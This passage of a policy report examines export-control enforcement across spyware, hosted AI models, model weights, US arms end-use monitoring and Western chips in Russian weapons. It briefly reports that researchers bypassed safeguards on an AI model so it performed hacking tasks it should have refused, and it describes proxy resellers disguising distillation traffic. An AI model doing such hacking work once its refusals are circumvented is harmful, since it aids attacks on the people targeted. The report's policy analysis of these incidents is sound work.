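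A few weeks after that report, Amnesty International's technical staff reported finding signs of a Pegasus infection, or an attempted one, on 37 of the 67 phones they had examined, all of which had numbers on a leaked list. In December 2024 a US judge held NSO liable for using WhatsApp to target about 1,400 devices, and penalised it for failing to produce evidence, including its source code. Because NSO resisted the court's demand for evidence, it would be a poor choice to audit its own customers.

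Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, operated through a group of companies in several countries. BIS put four of them, in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia, on the Entity List in July 2023. The intermediaries belonged to the supplier's own group, which makes it harder to tell which country's export authority should have approved a sale. In December 2025 Amnesty published details of a leaked training video in which Intellexa staff appeared to connect remotely to customers' live systems. If the video is what it seems, Intellexa could have checked for misuse at any time.

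Researchers gathered evidence against FinFisher, a spyware maker in Munich, without access to its files. Exports of such software from Germany to countries outside the EU had needed a licence since 2015. The researchers found a copy that had been used against Turkish opposition supporters in 2017, and evidence in the code that FinFisher had built it after the licence requirement began. The German government said it had not issued any licences. In 2023, after the company had become insolvent, prosecutors charged four former managers with selling the software to Turkey's intelligence service without permission.

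The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation also covers surveillance products that are not on its control list. Article 5, a catch-all provision, requires an exporter to get a licence if a national authority warns it that such a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such an intended use, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The regulation counts sending software electronically as an export, so an authority that learns of misuse may be able to block the next update even though it can't recover the original program.

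The catch-all is a sensible way to deal with products that change faster than a control list can be updated, but like any rule based on knowledge, it leaves exporters with less to report if they investigate less. The regulation also doesn't require the supplier to examine a customer's logs after delivery.

National authorities could make independent access to those logs a condition of the licence. Many intelligence agencies would refuse, and some would buy from a supplier elsewhere. Until suppliers and their customers accept this condition, the best evidence will probably keep coming from victims' phones, which reveal individual abuses but not how common they are.

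### Resold accounts for AI models

Most leading AI companies keep their best models on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. The developer can record every request, so it can learn far more about how its model is used than Cadence could learn about a chip design, but it may not know who is sending the requests.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell access in China. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they were using the answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The laboratories went through proxy services, which open many accounts and resell the access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests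 with those of ordinary customers.

The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so an auditor who examined each account separately might clear them all. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, related internet addresses and coordinated requests.

The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used third-party services to disguise the origin of their requests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the laboratories they accuse, and an outside auditor would need their logs to check the accusations. But the method they describe is cheap and simple, so somebody has probably tried it.

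Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with other companies and the authorities. A ban stops further requests, but a laboratory can keep training on the answers it already has. The developer therefore has to detect the pattern within days, because a review every six months would mostly document answers the laboratory had already collected.

### The control on model weights

Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without an account. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US export control on model weights, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the rate calculated earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to do that much training, so the control targeted only the largest developers.

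BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights, as National Law Review and A&O Shearman both report. Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked. It would at least have required developers to apply for permission before sending their weights to many foreign data centres, so BIS could have asked beforehand who would be able to copy them.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

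While the weights control was still in the regulations but unenforced, the Commerce Department used a different power against two Anthropic models. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards on the newly released Fable 5 and make it perform hacking tasks it should have refused. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for specific exports.

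The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more restricted model. It required a licence to give any foreign national access, including those inside the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, those employed by Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company may have had only 90 minutes to act. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

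A developer may have a user's name, payment card and internet address, but none of these establishes citizenship. A business customer may also let thousands of employees, or its own customers, use the model through one account. Anthropic could have started collecting passports, but it could not have collected them from all its users in one evening. Even a passport check would miss someone who borrowed or bought access from an approved user.

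The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the letter cited two powers, one to set interim controls on emerging technologies and one to stop diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second power poorly fits an order that also applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

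It also isn't clear that anything was exported. With rented computing power, BIS can point to a chip that went abroad and was then put to a different use. With a hosted model, the weights can stay in the United States while only requests and answers cross the border, a problem that Tech Policy Press also raises. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog accepts that each answer is released to the user, but notes that the letter was aimed at the models themselves. BIS has previously said that the mere possibility of access to controlled technology isn't a release.

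The government argues that it had to act quickly. A senior White House official said officials had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Even if the danger was serious, restricting access by nationality was a strange way to limit it, since an American criminal could have bypassed the safeguards in the same way.

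On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after agreeing to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. These terms are closer to a workable end-use control than the original order was, because a developer can examine an account's activity without knowing the user's nationality.

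Outsiders still can't check whether the arrangement works. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration reportedly finished a wider framework for reviewing powerful models in August but didn't publish it, so independent auditors can't test companies against its criteria. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the public doesn't know which models it covers.

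### What an auditor can still check after the sale

The effectiveness of export controls depends on whether the product still needs something from its supplier. The R Street Institute goes too far in arguing that controls work only where there are physical chokepoints and officials can track goods by serial number. Cadence's compliance staff found the company's diverted software through email addresses.

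| Item | What the supplier can see after delivery | How a user can avoid the check | When an audit is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-filtering device | Status messages and update requests | Block the messages and do without updates | While the device is online |
| Design software with expiring licences | Downloads, key requests and support calls | Use a cracked copy offline | At each renewal or download |
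| Spyware | Support requests, and possibly the customer's live system | Refuse to share the logs | After delivery, if the contract gives an outsider access |
| Hosted AI model | Every request and the account that sent it | Hide behind a reseller | Continuously |
| Model weights or design files | Nothing, unless the recipient agrees to monitoring | Copy the file | Before delivery |

A supplier can move some products up this table by changing how it sells them. For example, it could run the design software on its own servers, or issue licence keys that last three months instead of three years. Customers would then depend more on the supplier, and a chip designer may not want its unfinished designs on someone else's computers. But these conditions of sale seem reasonable for a customer that might be working for a listed military university.

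Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. The same is true of stolen weights. Counting chips wouldn't help much. A one-terabyte model would fit on 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two ordinary AI servers would be enough to run it, and an inspector would be unlikely to notice them in a large data centre.

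To be useful, an audit of model weights has to take place at the developer, before anyone has copied them. An auditor can check how many employees can read the complete file, whether copying it requires a second person's approval, and how quickly data can leave the servers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit the rate of outgoing data. At a limit of one gigabyte an hour, a one-terabyte file would take about six weeks to leave, which would give security staff time to notice.

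## What weapons monitoring has missed

AI chip audits are too new to have much of a track record, but the United States has monitored exported weapons for decades. Government auditors have reviewed that monitoring, in one case by trying to find individual guns. Their reports are probably the best evidence of how a serial number system works in actual warehouses with too few staff.

### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

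The Arms Export Control Act requires the US government to monitor what foreign buyers do with American arms. The standard isn't very demanding. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manual defines it as "reasonable assurance, to the extent practicable" that the buyer is obeying the rules on use, transfer and security.

DSCA manages Golden Sentry, the Defense Department's programme for arms that the US government itself supplies to other governments. According to *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring*, the recipient gives assurances before delivery about how it will use and protect the equipment, and accepts limits on passing it on.

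Most equipment then gets only routine monitoring. *Afghanistan Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that this meant officials noted whatever they happened to come across during other work, such as base visits, telephone calls and military ceremonies.

Enhanced monitoring is much stricter and covers items that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or could do serious harm in the wrong hands, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. In peacetime, US officials inspect the storage site, check every serial number within 90 days of arrival and repeat the count each year. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who reports to Congress on US aid to Ukraine, says these rules apply to 21 types of equipment.

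Items that must be counted once a year include the portable night-vision device, which costs about $16,000. An AI server can cost more than 16 times as much, but no general US rule requires anyone to count AI servers once a year.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme monitors arms that American companies sell abroad under licence. Embassy staff check some buyers before the department approves a licence and visit others after delivery. The department receives more than 20,000 licence applications a year and completes a few hundred checks. In many years, a fifth or more of those checks have been unfavourable, which can mean that the goods are missing, that the buyer wouldn't cooperate, or that nobody could confirm the order.

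That rate is not a reliable estimate for all exports, because officials choose to check the cases that look suspicious. Suppose they check 400 of 20,000 licences and get 100 unfavourable results. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 per cent, if they found every problem, to 25 per cent, or about 5,000 licences, if their choices were no better than chance. The State Department would have to check some licences at random to find out where in that range the true rate lies.

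### Iraq: two sets of records

In 2007 GAO compared two records of the equipment that US forces had given to the Iraqi army and police. One was a set of totals from the American commander who had run the programme. The other was the programme's property books, which were spreadsheets of what it had issued and to whom. GAO's *Stabilizing Iraq* (2007) gives these figures for equipment issued by September 2005:

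| Item | Commander's total | Property books | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK-47 rifles | 185,000 | 75,000 | 110,000 |
| Pistols | 170,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Body armour | 215,000 | 80,000 | 135,000 |
| Helmets | 140,000 | 25,000 | 115,000 |

The 190,000 weapons that made headlines were rifles and pistols. GAO compared paperwork and didn't count any weapons, and it said only that the military couldn't fully account for them. RFE/RL's *U.S. Weapons Given To Iraqi Forces Reported Missing* (2007) said they were missing.

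Some of the 190,000 weapons were probably stolen or sold. Others could have been with the Iraqi soldiers who were supposed to have them but missing from the records, because the programme kept no central record until December 2005 and then had to reconstruct the earlier period. The commander's totals may also have been wrong. GAO thought they were good enough for a broad comparison but couldn't fully establish how accurate they were.

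The rules had been reasonable. Orders from 2004 required US forces to record serial numbers and get a signature for each weapon, though not to collect the records in one place. But the command had too few people to carry out the orders, and it had no working distribution network until mid-2005. The orders had lapsed by November 2005, but officials couldn't tell GAO exactly when because they had lost that information in a computer failure.

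### Afghanistan: looking for 245 guns

GAO used a better method in Afghanistan. The United States had bought 242,203 weapons for Afghan forces and shipped them between December 2004 and June 2008. The buying agencies had no serial numbers for 46,532 of these weapons, so nobody could trace them individually. The numbers were missing largely because the army hadn't required some of its suppliers to provide them.

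That left 195,671 weapons with serial numbers. GAO drew a random sample of 245, went to Kabul in August 2008 and tried to find each weapon or a record of what had happened to it. It estimated that about 41,000 of the weapons with serial numbers had no record of their location or fate. Adding the weapons without serial numbers brought the estimate to about 87,000, or 36 per cent of all the weapons, with a margin of error of up to 10,000.

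As in Iraq, a weapon without a record might still have been where it belonged. But the estimate could also understate losses, because GAO counted a gun as accounted for if the US-led training command had a record of issuing it to an Afghan unit. That record couldn't show whether the unit still had it.

There was reason to doubt that the units did. American contractors working with the Afghan police reported several cases of officers allegedly selling weapons to insurgents. In Paktika province, the police logistics chief repeatedly refused to produce a list of serial numbers. The training command had begun routine monitoring of police weapons in only 31 of the country's 365 police districts, because the others were too dangerous.

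Weapons could also disappear before any Afghan unit received them. At Kabul airport, US staff counted pallets rather than individual weapons. Afghan soldiers then drove the weapons to the depots without an escort. The command did its first full count of the depots in June 2008, after storing weapons there for more than five years. Within a month it discovered that 47 pistols had been stolen. Nobody could say how many thefts it had missed during the years without a count.

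The command issued 2,410 night-vision devices from July 2007 and did no enhanced monitoring of them for 15 months. DSCA didn't require this monitoring because the command had bought the devices directly and DSCA didn't know they existed. By the end of those 15 months every device would have been overdue for inspection, but when the command counted them, only ten (0.4 per cent) were missing.

This is only one case, and soldiers may take better care of night-vision equipment than of pistols. But it shows that the share of items left unchecked can be very different from the share lost.

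Five years after GAO's warnings, the special inspector general for Afghanistan was still finding incomplete inventories, according to Government Executive's *The Afghan Military’s Tracking of U.S.-Supplied Weapons Is Sloppy at Best* (2014). By then the Defense Department had supplied more than 747,000 weapons and related items, worth $626 million.

### Ukraine: a billion dollars overdue

The US military suspended normal inspections in Ukraine a few days before Russia invaded in February 2022, as most embassy staff left. The invasion then made those inspections impossible. Thousands of missiles arrived within months, but the Defense Department had no procedure for counting weapons in a war zone until that December.

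The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that by June 2023 the United States and its allies had given Ukraine about $1.699 billion of equipment that required enhanced monitoring. Items worth $1.005 billion, or 59 per cent, were overdue for a serial number check.

The auditors also drew a random sample of 303 items from the department's database. Between February 2022 and March 2023, US staff checked 15 of them in Ukraine and 47 at supply bases in a neighbouring country, and Ukrainian forces checked 73. On 1 April 2023, 192 of the 303 were overdue for a check.

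An overdue item is one that nobody counted on time. It may be in a storeroom, at the front or already fired. The inspector general said that looking for diversion was outside the evaluation's scope, so the billion dollars isn't an estimate of what Ukraine lost or sold.

By May 2024, only 12 per cent of the items were overdue, down from 60 per cent a year earlier. The value of the overdue items had fallen to $200 million, even though Ukraine had received much more equipment. The Intercept (2025) uses Ukraine as an example of how tracking weapons stops leaks, and credits expanded monitoring and extra staff.

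The share of US-supplied weapons in Ukraine that were overdue for inventory fell, but the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) shows that much of the improvement came from a change in who counted them. New wartime rules let Ukrainian forces inventory the weapons themselves and send the results to the US office in Kyiv every quarter. When they reported that a missile had been fired or destroyed, the office marked it inactive and took it off the overdue list, so these reports lowered the overdue rate just as finding a missile did.

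This was a sensible compromise, since American officials couldn't tour the front line. But the reports listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up that Ukrainian forces later found they still had. These mistakes were probably innocent, since a thief would be unlikely to correct the record. But someone who wanted to sell a missile could have reported it as fired, and the US office would have had little way to check.

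The reports also came late. Almost half of the losses listed in the report for early 2024 had happened before November 2023, some as far back as February 2022. About two thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and nobody had ever counted 91 per cent of those. The inspector general thought Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them, which is plausible because more than half were missiles and other single-use items.

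The largest remaining gap involved weapons that other countries had bought from the United States and then passed to Ukraine. The database had no inventory data for 30 per cent of these. The State Department approved the transfers, but it often didn't tell the Defense Department staff who were supposed to count the weapons. Staff at the US military office in the donor country sometimes didn't know either. In February 2026 the president ordered a reform of the process for such transfers and a review of enhanced monitoring, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*.

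The State Department had trouble with its own share of the monitoring. Its inspector general found that the embassy in Kyiv had made only limited in-person checks on property worth $311.7 million, the trade newsletter WTTL reports. The department's law enforcement bureau ended a contract for outside monitors in March 2023 and was still looking for a replacement in mid-2026.

As of June 2026 the Defense Department had found no credible evidence that anyone had illicitly diverted or misused the weapons it gave Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. That finding doesn't cover weapons captured by Russian forces, which the department doesn't count as illicit diversion. Still, after four years of close attention, auditors, journalists and Russian propagandists would probably have uncovered any large-scale diversion, but they might well have missed the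 loss of a few dozen night-vision devices.

Peacetime institutions don't guarantee good records either. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) covered a country with a wealthy, well-organised army. Defense News (2025) reports that the auditors again found gaps and blamed them on too few staff and the changed conditions since the war in Gaza began. They warned that adversaries could get hold of sensitive technology, but the warning doesn't show that any did.

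### When the buyer passes the weapons on

Counting weapons at the buyer's depot can reveal theft or carelessness. It is less useful when the buyer is a government that has decided to give the weapons to someone else, because that government also controls what inspectors see.

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, spent three years recording arms captured from Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Its investigators photographed the markings and serial numbers, then asked manufacturers and exporting governments who had bought each item. In 2017 they reported that some weapons made in eastern Europe had been sold to the United States and Saudi Arabia, which had apparently passed them to Syrian opposition groups. Islamic State fighters then captured or otherwise acquired them.

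In about two months, one anti-tank weapon went from a factory in the European Union to a US buyer, then to an armed group in Syria, and then to Islamic State in Iraq. A yearly inventory would have been too slow to catch it. In many of the sales, the buyers promised not to transfer the weapons without the exporting country's consent, and the organisation found that they had broken those promises. Checking the buyers' identities would have raised no concerns, because the buyers were who they said they were.

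Most of Islamic State's arms came from other sources, including captured Iraqi and Syrian stocks. These purchases matter here because the weapons were diverted even though the exporting governments had done the paperwork.

Switzerland had a similar experience with hand grenades. It sold about 225,000 of them to the United Arab Emirates in 2003 and 2004, and the Emirates promised not to re-export them. The Swiss government did not learn that some had left the country until 2012, when a journalist's photograph from Syria showed a Swiss grenade in the hands of rebels. A joint Swiss and Emirati inquiry concluded that the Emirates had given some of the grenades to Jordan in 2004, and that they had apparently gone from there to Syria.

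More recent evidence comes from Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since 2023. In April 2025 the broadcaster France 24 traced mortar shells found there to a Bulgarian manufacturer, which had sold them to the Emirates in 2019. Bulgaria said it had not approved any re-export. A month later Amnesty International identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly supplied them.

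The Emirates denies arming the Rapid Support Forces. The markings on a shell can show who made it and who first bought it, but not who carried it into Sudan. Similarly, the serial number in the Shanghai loan file couldn't show who had moved the Nvidia rack. The Bulgarian shells are stronger evidence than a single rifle would be because they came from a known order for a known buyer, but they don't show whether an official, an officer or a middleman sent them on.

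### Swiss and German visits after delivery

Switzerland responded to the grenade case by changing its rules in 2012. Its government can now make inspections a condition of the sale, and officials can later visit to check whether the weapons are still there.

The clearest result came from Lebanon, where Switzerland had delivered ten assault rifles and 30 submachine guns in 2016. When Swiss officials went to see them in 2018, they could find only nine of the 40. Switzerland then stopped approving arms exports to the country. A short list, a named recipient and the right to ask to see each weapon were enough for the officials to find a problem that the delivery papers would not have shown.

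Germany adopted a similar policy in 2015, mainly for small arms sold to governments outside the EU and its close allies. Its first inspectors went to India in 2017 to look at sniper rifles. The German government reported no violations from its early checks.

That good result calls for some caution because the inspectors visit only a few countries a year, announce their visits in advance, and go only where buyers have agreed to let them in. A government that planned to send rifles to a militia would try to buy them somewhere with no inspections, or keep enough of them to show the inspectors. The checks may have succeeded in deterring some of those buyers, but that would not appear in inspection reports.

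Visits also work better for some weapons than others. An official can ask to see 40 guns, but a buyer missing 5,000 grenades can say that its soldiers threw them in training. Inspections would therefore have worked rather badly for the grenades that led Switzerland to introduce them.

### What carries over to chips

Auditors could report that a billion dollars' worth of weapons in Ukraine was overdue for inventory because the Defense Department required the weapons to be listed and counted by a set date. Those requirements are part of why the weapons audits look damning. BIS has no general requirement to list AI chips or to count them by a set date, so a chip auditor couldn't yet produce a similar figure.

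The most avoidable failure was in Afghanistan, where the army bought 46,532 guns without getting their serial numbers. Requiring the numbers in the purchase contract would have cost almost nothing, and they were very hard to recover once the guns were in the field. BIS risks the same problem with its monthly reports on chip sales, which also leave out serial numbers.

Monitoring is also weak for purchases outside the usual channel. DSCA couldn't monitor the Afghan night-vision devices because another part of the military had bought them, and it had trouble monitoring weapons that reached Ukraine through allies. The equivalent for chips is a sale through a server builder or reseller. Nvidia left 50,000 chips sold this way out of its figures for Megaspeed.

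If BIS starts to measure how many chips are overdue for a check, it should avoid a single rate like the one for Ukraine, because it could halve such a rate by accepting more of the owners' own lists. It would be more informative to publish separate figures for the chips that inspectors have seen, those that only the owner has reported and those that nobody can account for.

Staff shortages appear in all of these audits, including audits of programmes that had billions of dollars and Congress's attention. BIS has far fewer people abroad than the Defense Department. A chip inspection scheme that needs hundreds of trained inspectors will probably end up like the Afghan one, where the plan was good but only 31 of 365 districts were visited.

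AI chips are easier to account for than weapons. Soldiers fire missiles and lose rifles in battle, so inspectors in Ukraine often had to accept that a missing weapon had been used or lost. Few chips fail in a year, so a data centre operator can't plausibly explain 2,000 missing chips by saying they were used up in training AI models.

Chips also tend to stay together, because a large set of AI chips needs a building with megawatts of power and substantial cooling. Most of the buildings that matter are in places like Johor, where the main obstacle to a visit is getting permission. The Afghan command, by contrast, gave out weapons to police posts across a country at war, many of which inspectors couldn't reach. A running chip can also prove its identity and roughly how far away it is, whereas someone has to open the packaging and read the label to identify a crated Javelin missile or a boxed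 server.

Permission to inspect may be harder to get for chips. A government that receives Javelin missiles has already agreed to American inspections and usually wants more of them. The owner of an AI server is often a private company that bought it from a reseller and has no agreement with the US government. BIS could follow the Swiss approach and write a right to inspect into each licence, but for sales that need no licence it would have to rely on contracts between companies.

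The Emirates is an important test case because approved buyers there can receive advanced chips without a licence. The allegations about Sudan concern weapons and aren't evidence that anyone in the Emirates has diverted a chip, but they suggest that the United States shouldn't accept a friendly government's promise in place of a count of the chips. Counting would be fairly quick in large data centres, and the Emirates could use the results to answer its critics.

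A count would still settle less for chips than for missiles, which nobody can rent out over the internet.

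## How Western electronics reached Russian weapons

Unlike the American inspectors in Ukraine, who had a list of weapons to find, investigators who study Russian weapons there start with a chip from the wreckage of a missile and try to find out who sold it. Most of these chips are cheap, ordinary parts that also go into cars and medical equipment. The United States, the European Union and their partners have tightly restricted exports of them to Russia since its full-scale invasion in February 2022. The war has therefore become a large test of whether anyone can trace mass-produced parts through distributors.

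### From the wreckage to the first buyer

Investigators from Conflict Armament Research open recovered weapons and photograph the markings on their chips. The part number identifies the model, a lot code identifies the batch, and a date code shows when the chip was made. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* describes a diode from a Geran-4 attack drone that Ukraine shot down in August 2026. The diode's date code, 2607, means it was made in the seventh week of 2026.

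The investigators then send the maker a trace request to learn who first bought chips from that batch. They compare the answers from many makers to find customers that keep appearing. Finally, they search trade records to see whether those customers still get chips through companies in other countries.

Spleeters (2024), the organisation's deputy director of operations, testified that by February 2024 it had taken apart more than 220 Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapon systems and recorded over 10,000 semiconductors. It had sent more than 1,000 trace requests and received about 350 replies. From these it identified more than 200 companies of interest that weren't under sanctions, half of them outside Russia.

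Efforts to trace these parts usually end at a distributor. Spleeters testified that manufacturers know little about where their products go beyond one or two layers of distribution. Many don't require distributors to report their customers, and confidentiality clauses can stop companies from sharing the names they do have. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, told the Kyiv Independent that parts pass through three or four front companies. Customs records can reveal the last of these, because it ships the goods to Russia. But a sale between two companies in Hong Kong leaves no customs record because it crosses no border, so the middle of the chain is often missing.

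A newer problem is that some chips reach Russia inside other products. Shumlianskyi reports in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* that the Geran-4 and newer Geran-5 drones use flight computers containing Western chips, built by a Chinese manufacturer specifically for the Russian drone factory. A customs form would list the computer, not the chips inside it, and the chip sale to the Chinese manufacturer might have looked like ordinary business.

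Manufacturers offer other explanations. The Russian news site The Insider reports that the German chipmaker Infineon called a transistor from a Geran-4 a probable counterfeit, and that the connector maker Harting said people could remove its parts from civilian equipment. An executive at the chipmaker AMD said that traced components are often old, sometimes decades old (Army Technology). Some are, such as a processor marked 1986 on a board from an Iskander-M missile (Interfax-Ukraine, *Presidential commissioner*). But old stock can't explain the August drone, in which all twelve parts with readable dates were from 2024 or later, including seven from 2026.

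### What investigators found in the weapons

Byrne, Somerville and colleagues examined 27 Russian military systems in *Silicon Lifeline*, a 2022 study published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They found at least 450 types of foreign component, 318 of them American. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had recorded 2,797 foreign components by early 2024, 72 per cent of them American. By November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors had counted more than 16,000, with markings from companies in over 30 countries.

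These samples include only weapons that fell where Ukraine could collect them and parts whose markings survived, so they aren't random. A count also gives a one-cent component the same weight as a processor, so it can't show how many chips Russia imports or which ones it would struggle to replace.

Chinese parts made up 65 per cent of the foreign electronics in Geran-2 drones by May 2026, but more than 70 per cent of those in the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 were American. Vlasiuk says Russia replaced American processors in its Kinzhal missiles with its own in 2023 but has since gone back to American ones. He is lobbying for tougher sanctions, but the large share of American parts in the newer drones is consistent with his account.

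### Through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates

Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) could see more of the later legs because they had records of individual Russian import transactions. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock et al., 2024), they traced $8.77 billion of priority battlefield goods that Russia imported from January to October 2023. The table gives the share linked to countries that had restricted exports to Russia.

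| Stage | Share linked to those countries |
|---|---|
| Maker's headquarters | 43.9% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% |
| Last shipment to Russia | 4.8% |

Customs officers in those countries could therefore have stopped less than 5 per cent of the goods on the final leg. Of the goods, 53 per cent left from China, 23 per cent from Hong Kong, and about 5 per cent each from Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Hong Kong traders made 31 per cent of the final sales, so some of them were presumably selling goods that left from elsewhere.

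### What the chipmakers did when asked

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined four American companies whose chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. It found that Texas Instruments had received more than 100 trace requests since August 2022 and hadn't answered any by July 2024. Analog Devices hadn't engaged with its 20 requests by March 2024. AMD took three to four months to respond but gave useful details, such as the distributor and the intended end user where it had them. Intel took between one and 14 months, and once answered a question about distributors by pointing to the list on its website.

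These delays matter because the goods move quickly. In September 2026, Ukraine found a seven-month-old transistor in a Geran-5. More than two thirds of Intel's replies took six months or longer, and in that time the seller could have closed one front company and opened another.

The companies could have found some suspicious customers themselves. In early 2024 BIS gave each of the four companies customs data to compare with its own sales records, and all four found customers that might have been supplying Russia. KSE had used similar data in a June 2023 report. Banks contacted KSE to ask how to use the data, but no chipmaker did.

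The companies also didn't check all their distributors every year. In July 2023 someone sent Texas Instruments photographs of boxes that a customer of its largest distributor was allegedly sending to Russia. Texas Instruments blocked the customer but didn't audit the distributor. Analog Devices did more, and its screening team blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 financial year.

At a hearing in September 2024, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments said they were working with non-profit organisations to answer trace requests better (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The subcommittee's second report, in December, called the Commerce Department's efforts to keep advanced chips from Russia and China "inadequate" and said those efforts needed more money (Fortune, 2024).

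### The priority list, named addresses and the EU clause

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a common list of high-priority items, which by 2024 covered 50 customs codes in several tiers. Tier 1 contains the integrated circuits that matter most for precision-guided weapons. Lower tiers include other electronics, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. The list gives banks and freight companies a short set of codes to check. But each code covers a whole category of goods, so a processor for a missile can fall under the same code as one for a washing machine.

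BIS also sent companies letters naming risky customers and suppliers. Because a smuggler can replace a blacklisted company within days, BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List in June 2024, which extended the licence requirement to other companies using those addresses. TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* describes an investigation that found nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods to Russia between 2022 and 2024, some of which passed through a single Hong Kong address. However, a smuggler can rent another office, and honest companies may share a registered address with a front company.

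Since March 2024, the EU has required exporters selling certain sensitive goods to most countries outside the EU to include a clause in the sales contract that forbids re-export to Russia. The contract must also provide adequate remedies if the buyer breaks the clause, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority. The clause binds the exporter's direct buyer, who might sign it in good faith and then sell to a company that has signed nothing. The clause works better if it also requires the buyer to impose the same terms on its customers and report who they are.

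### Volumes, prices and routes

Direct exports to Russia from the countries that imposed the controls have almost disappeared. The size of the fall in Russia's total imports is less clear. Bilousova and colleagues put the fall in monthly imports of battlefield goods at 10 per cent in 2023, although their ten-month total implies about 16 per cent. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that imports of the high-priority items fell by more than half for an extended period.

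The 2024 study used Russian import records. Those records are no longer complete, so the 2026 study relied on what other countries reported selling to Russia, and those countries have a reason to hide such sales. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the newer figure suggests.

China's share of the trade rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to at least 75 per cent. Less of it went through Russia's neighbours than early reports implied. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) estimates that rerouting through the Caucasus and Central Asia offset less than 10 per cent of the sanctions' overall impact, though it replaced more than half of the lost trade for many products.

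Chinese exporters also charged Russia 87 per cent more for export-controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while their prices for similar goods elsewhere rose 9 per cent, according to a Bank of Finland study reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). For example, Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that Russia spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings while the quantity it received fell 13 per cent, so the price roughly doubled.

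Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in the second edition of KSE's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods. Russia already paid more before the war, perhaps because it bought better goods or smaller batches. Across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent extra for most of the war. The researchers warn that the results depend heavily on how they calculate prices, and they make no claim about what caused the increase.

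Governments introduced several measures at about the same time, so it is difficult to credit any one of them. None of these trade studies isolates the effect of the EU clause. The clearest sudden change followed a threat to banks. India's exports to Russia of one tier of electronics reached $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for handling such trade. The timing doesn't prove that the warning caused the fall, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

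Russia still gets enough parts to expand missile production. Defense News' *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (2026) reports that Russia is raising output of ballistic and high-speed missiles to more than 100 a month, and that its suppliers can replace intermediaries almost as quickly as governments sanction them.

### Which lessons apply to AI servers

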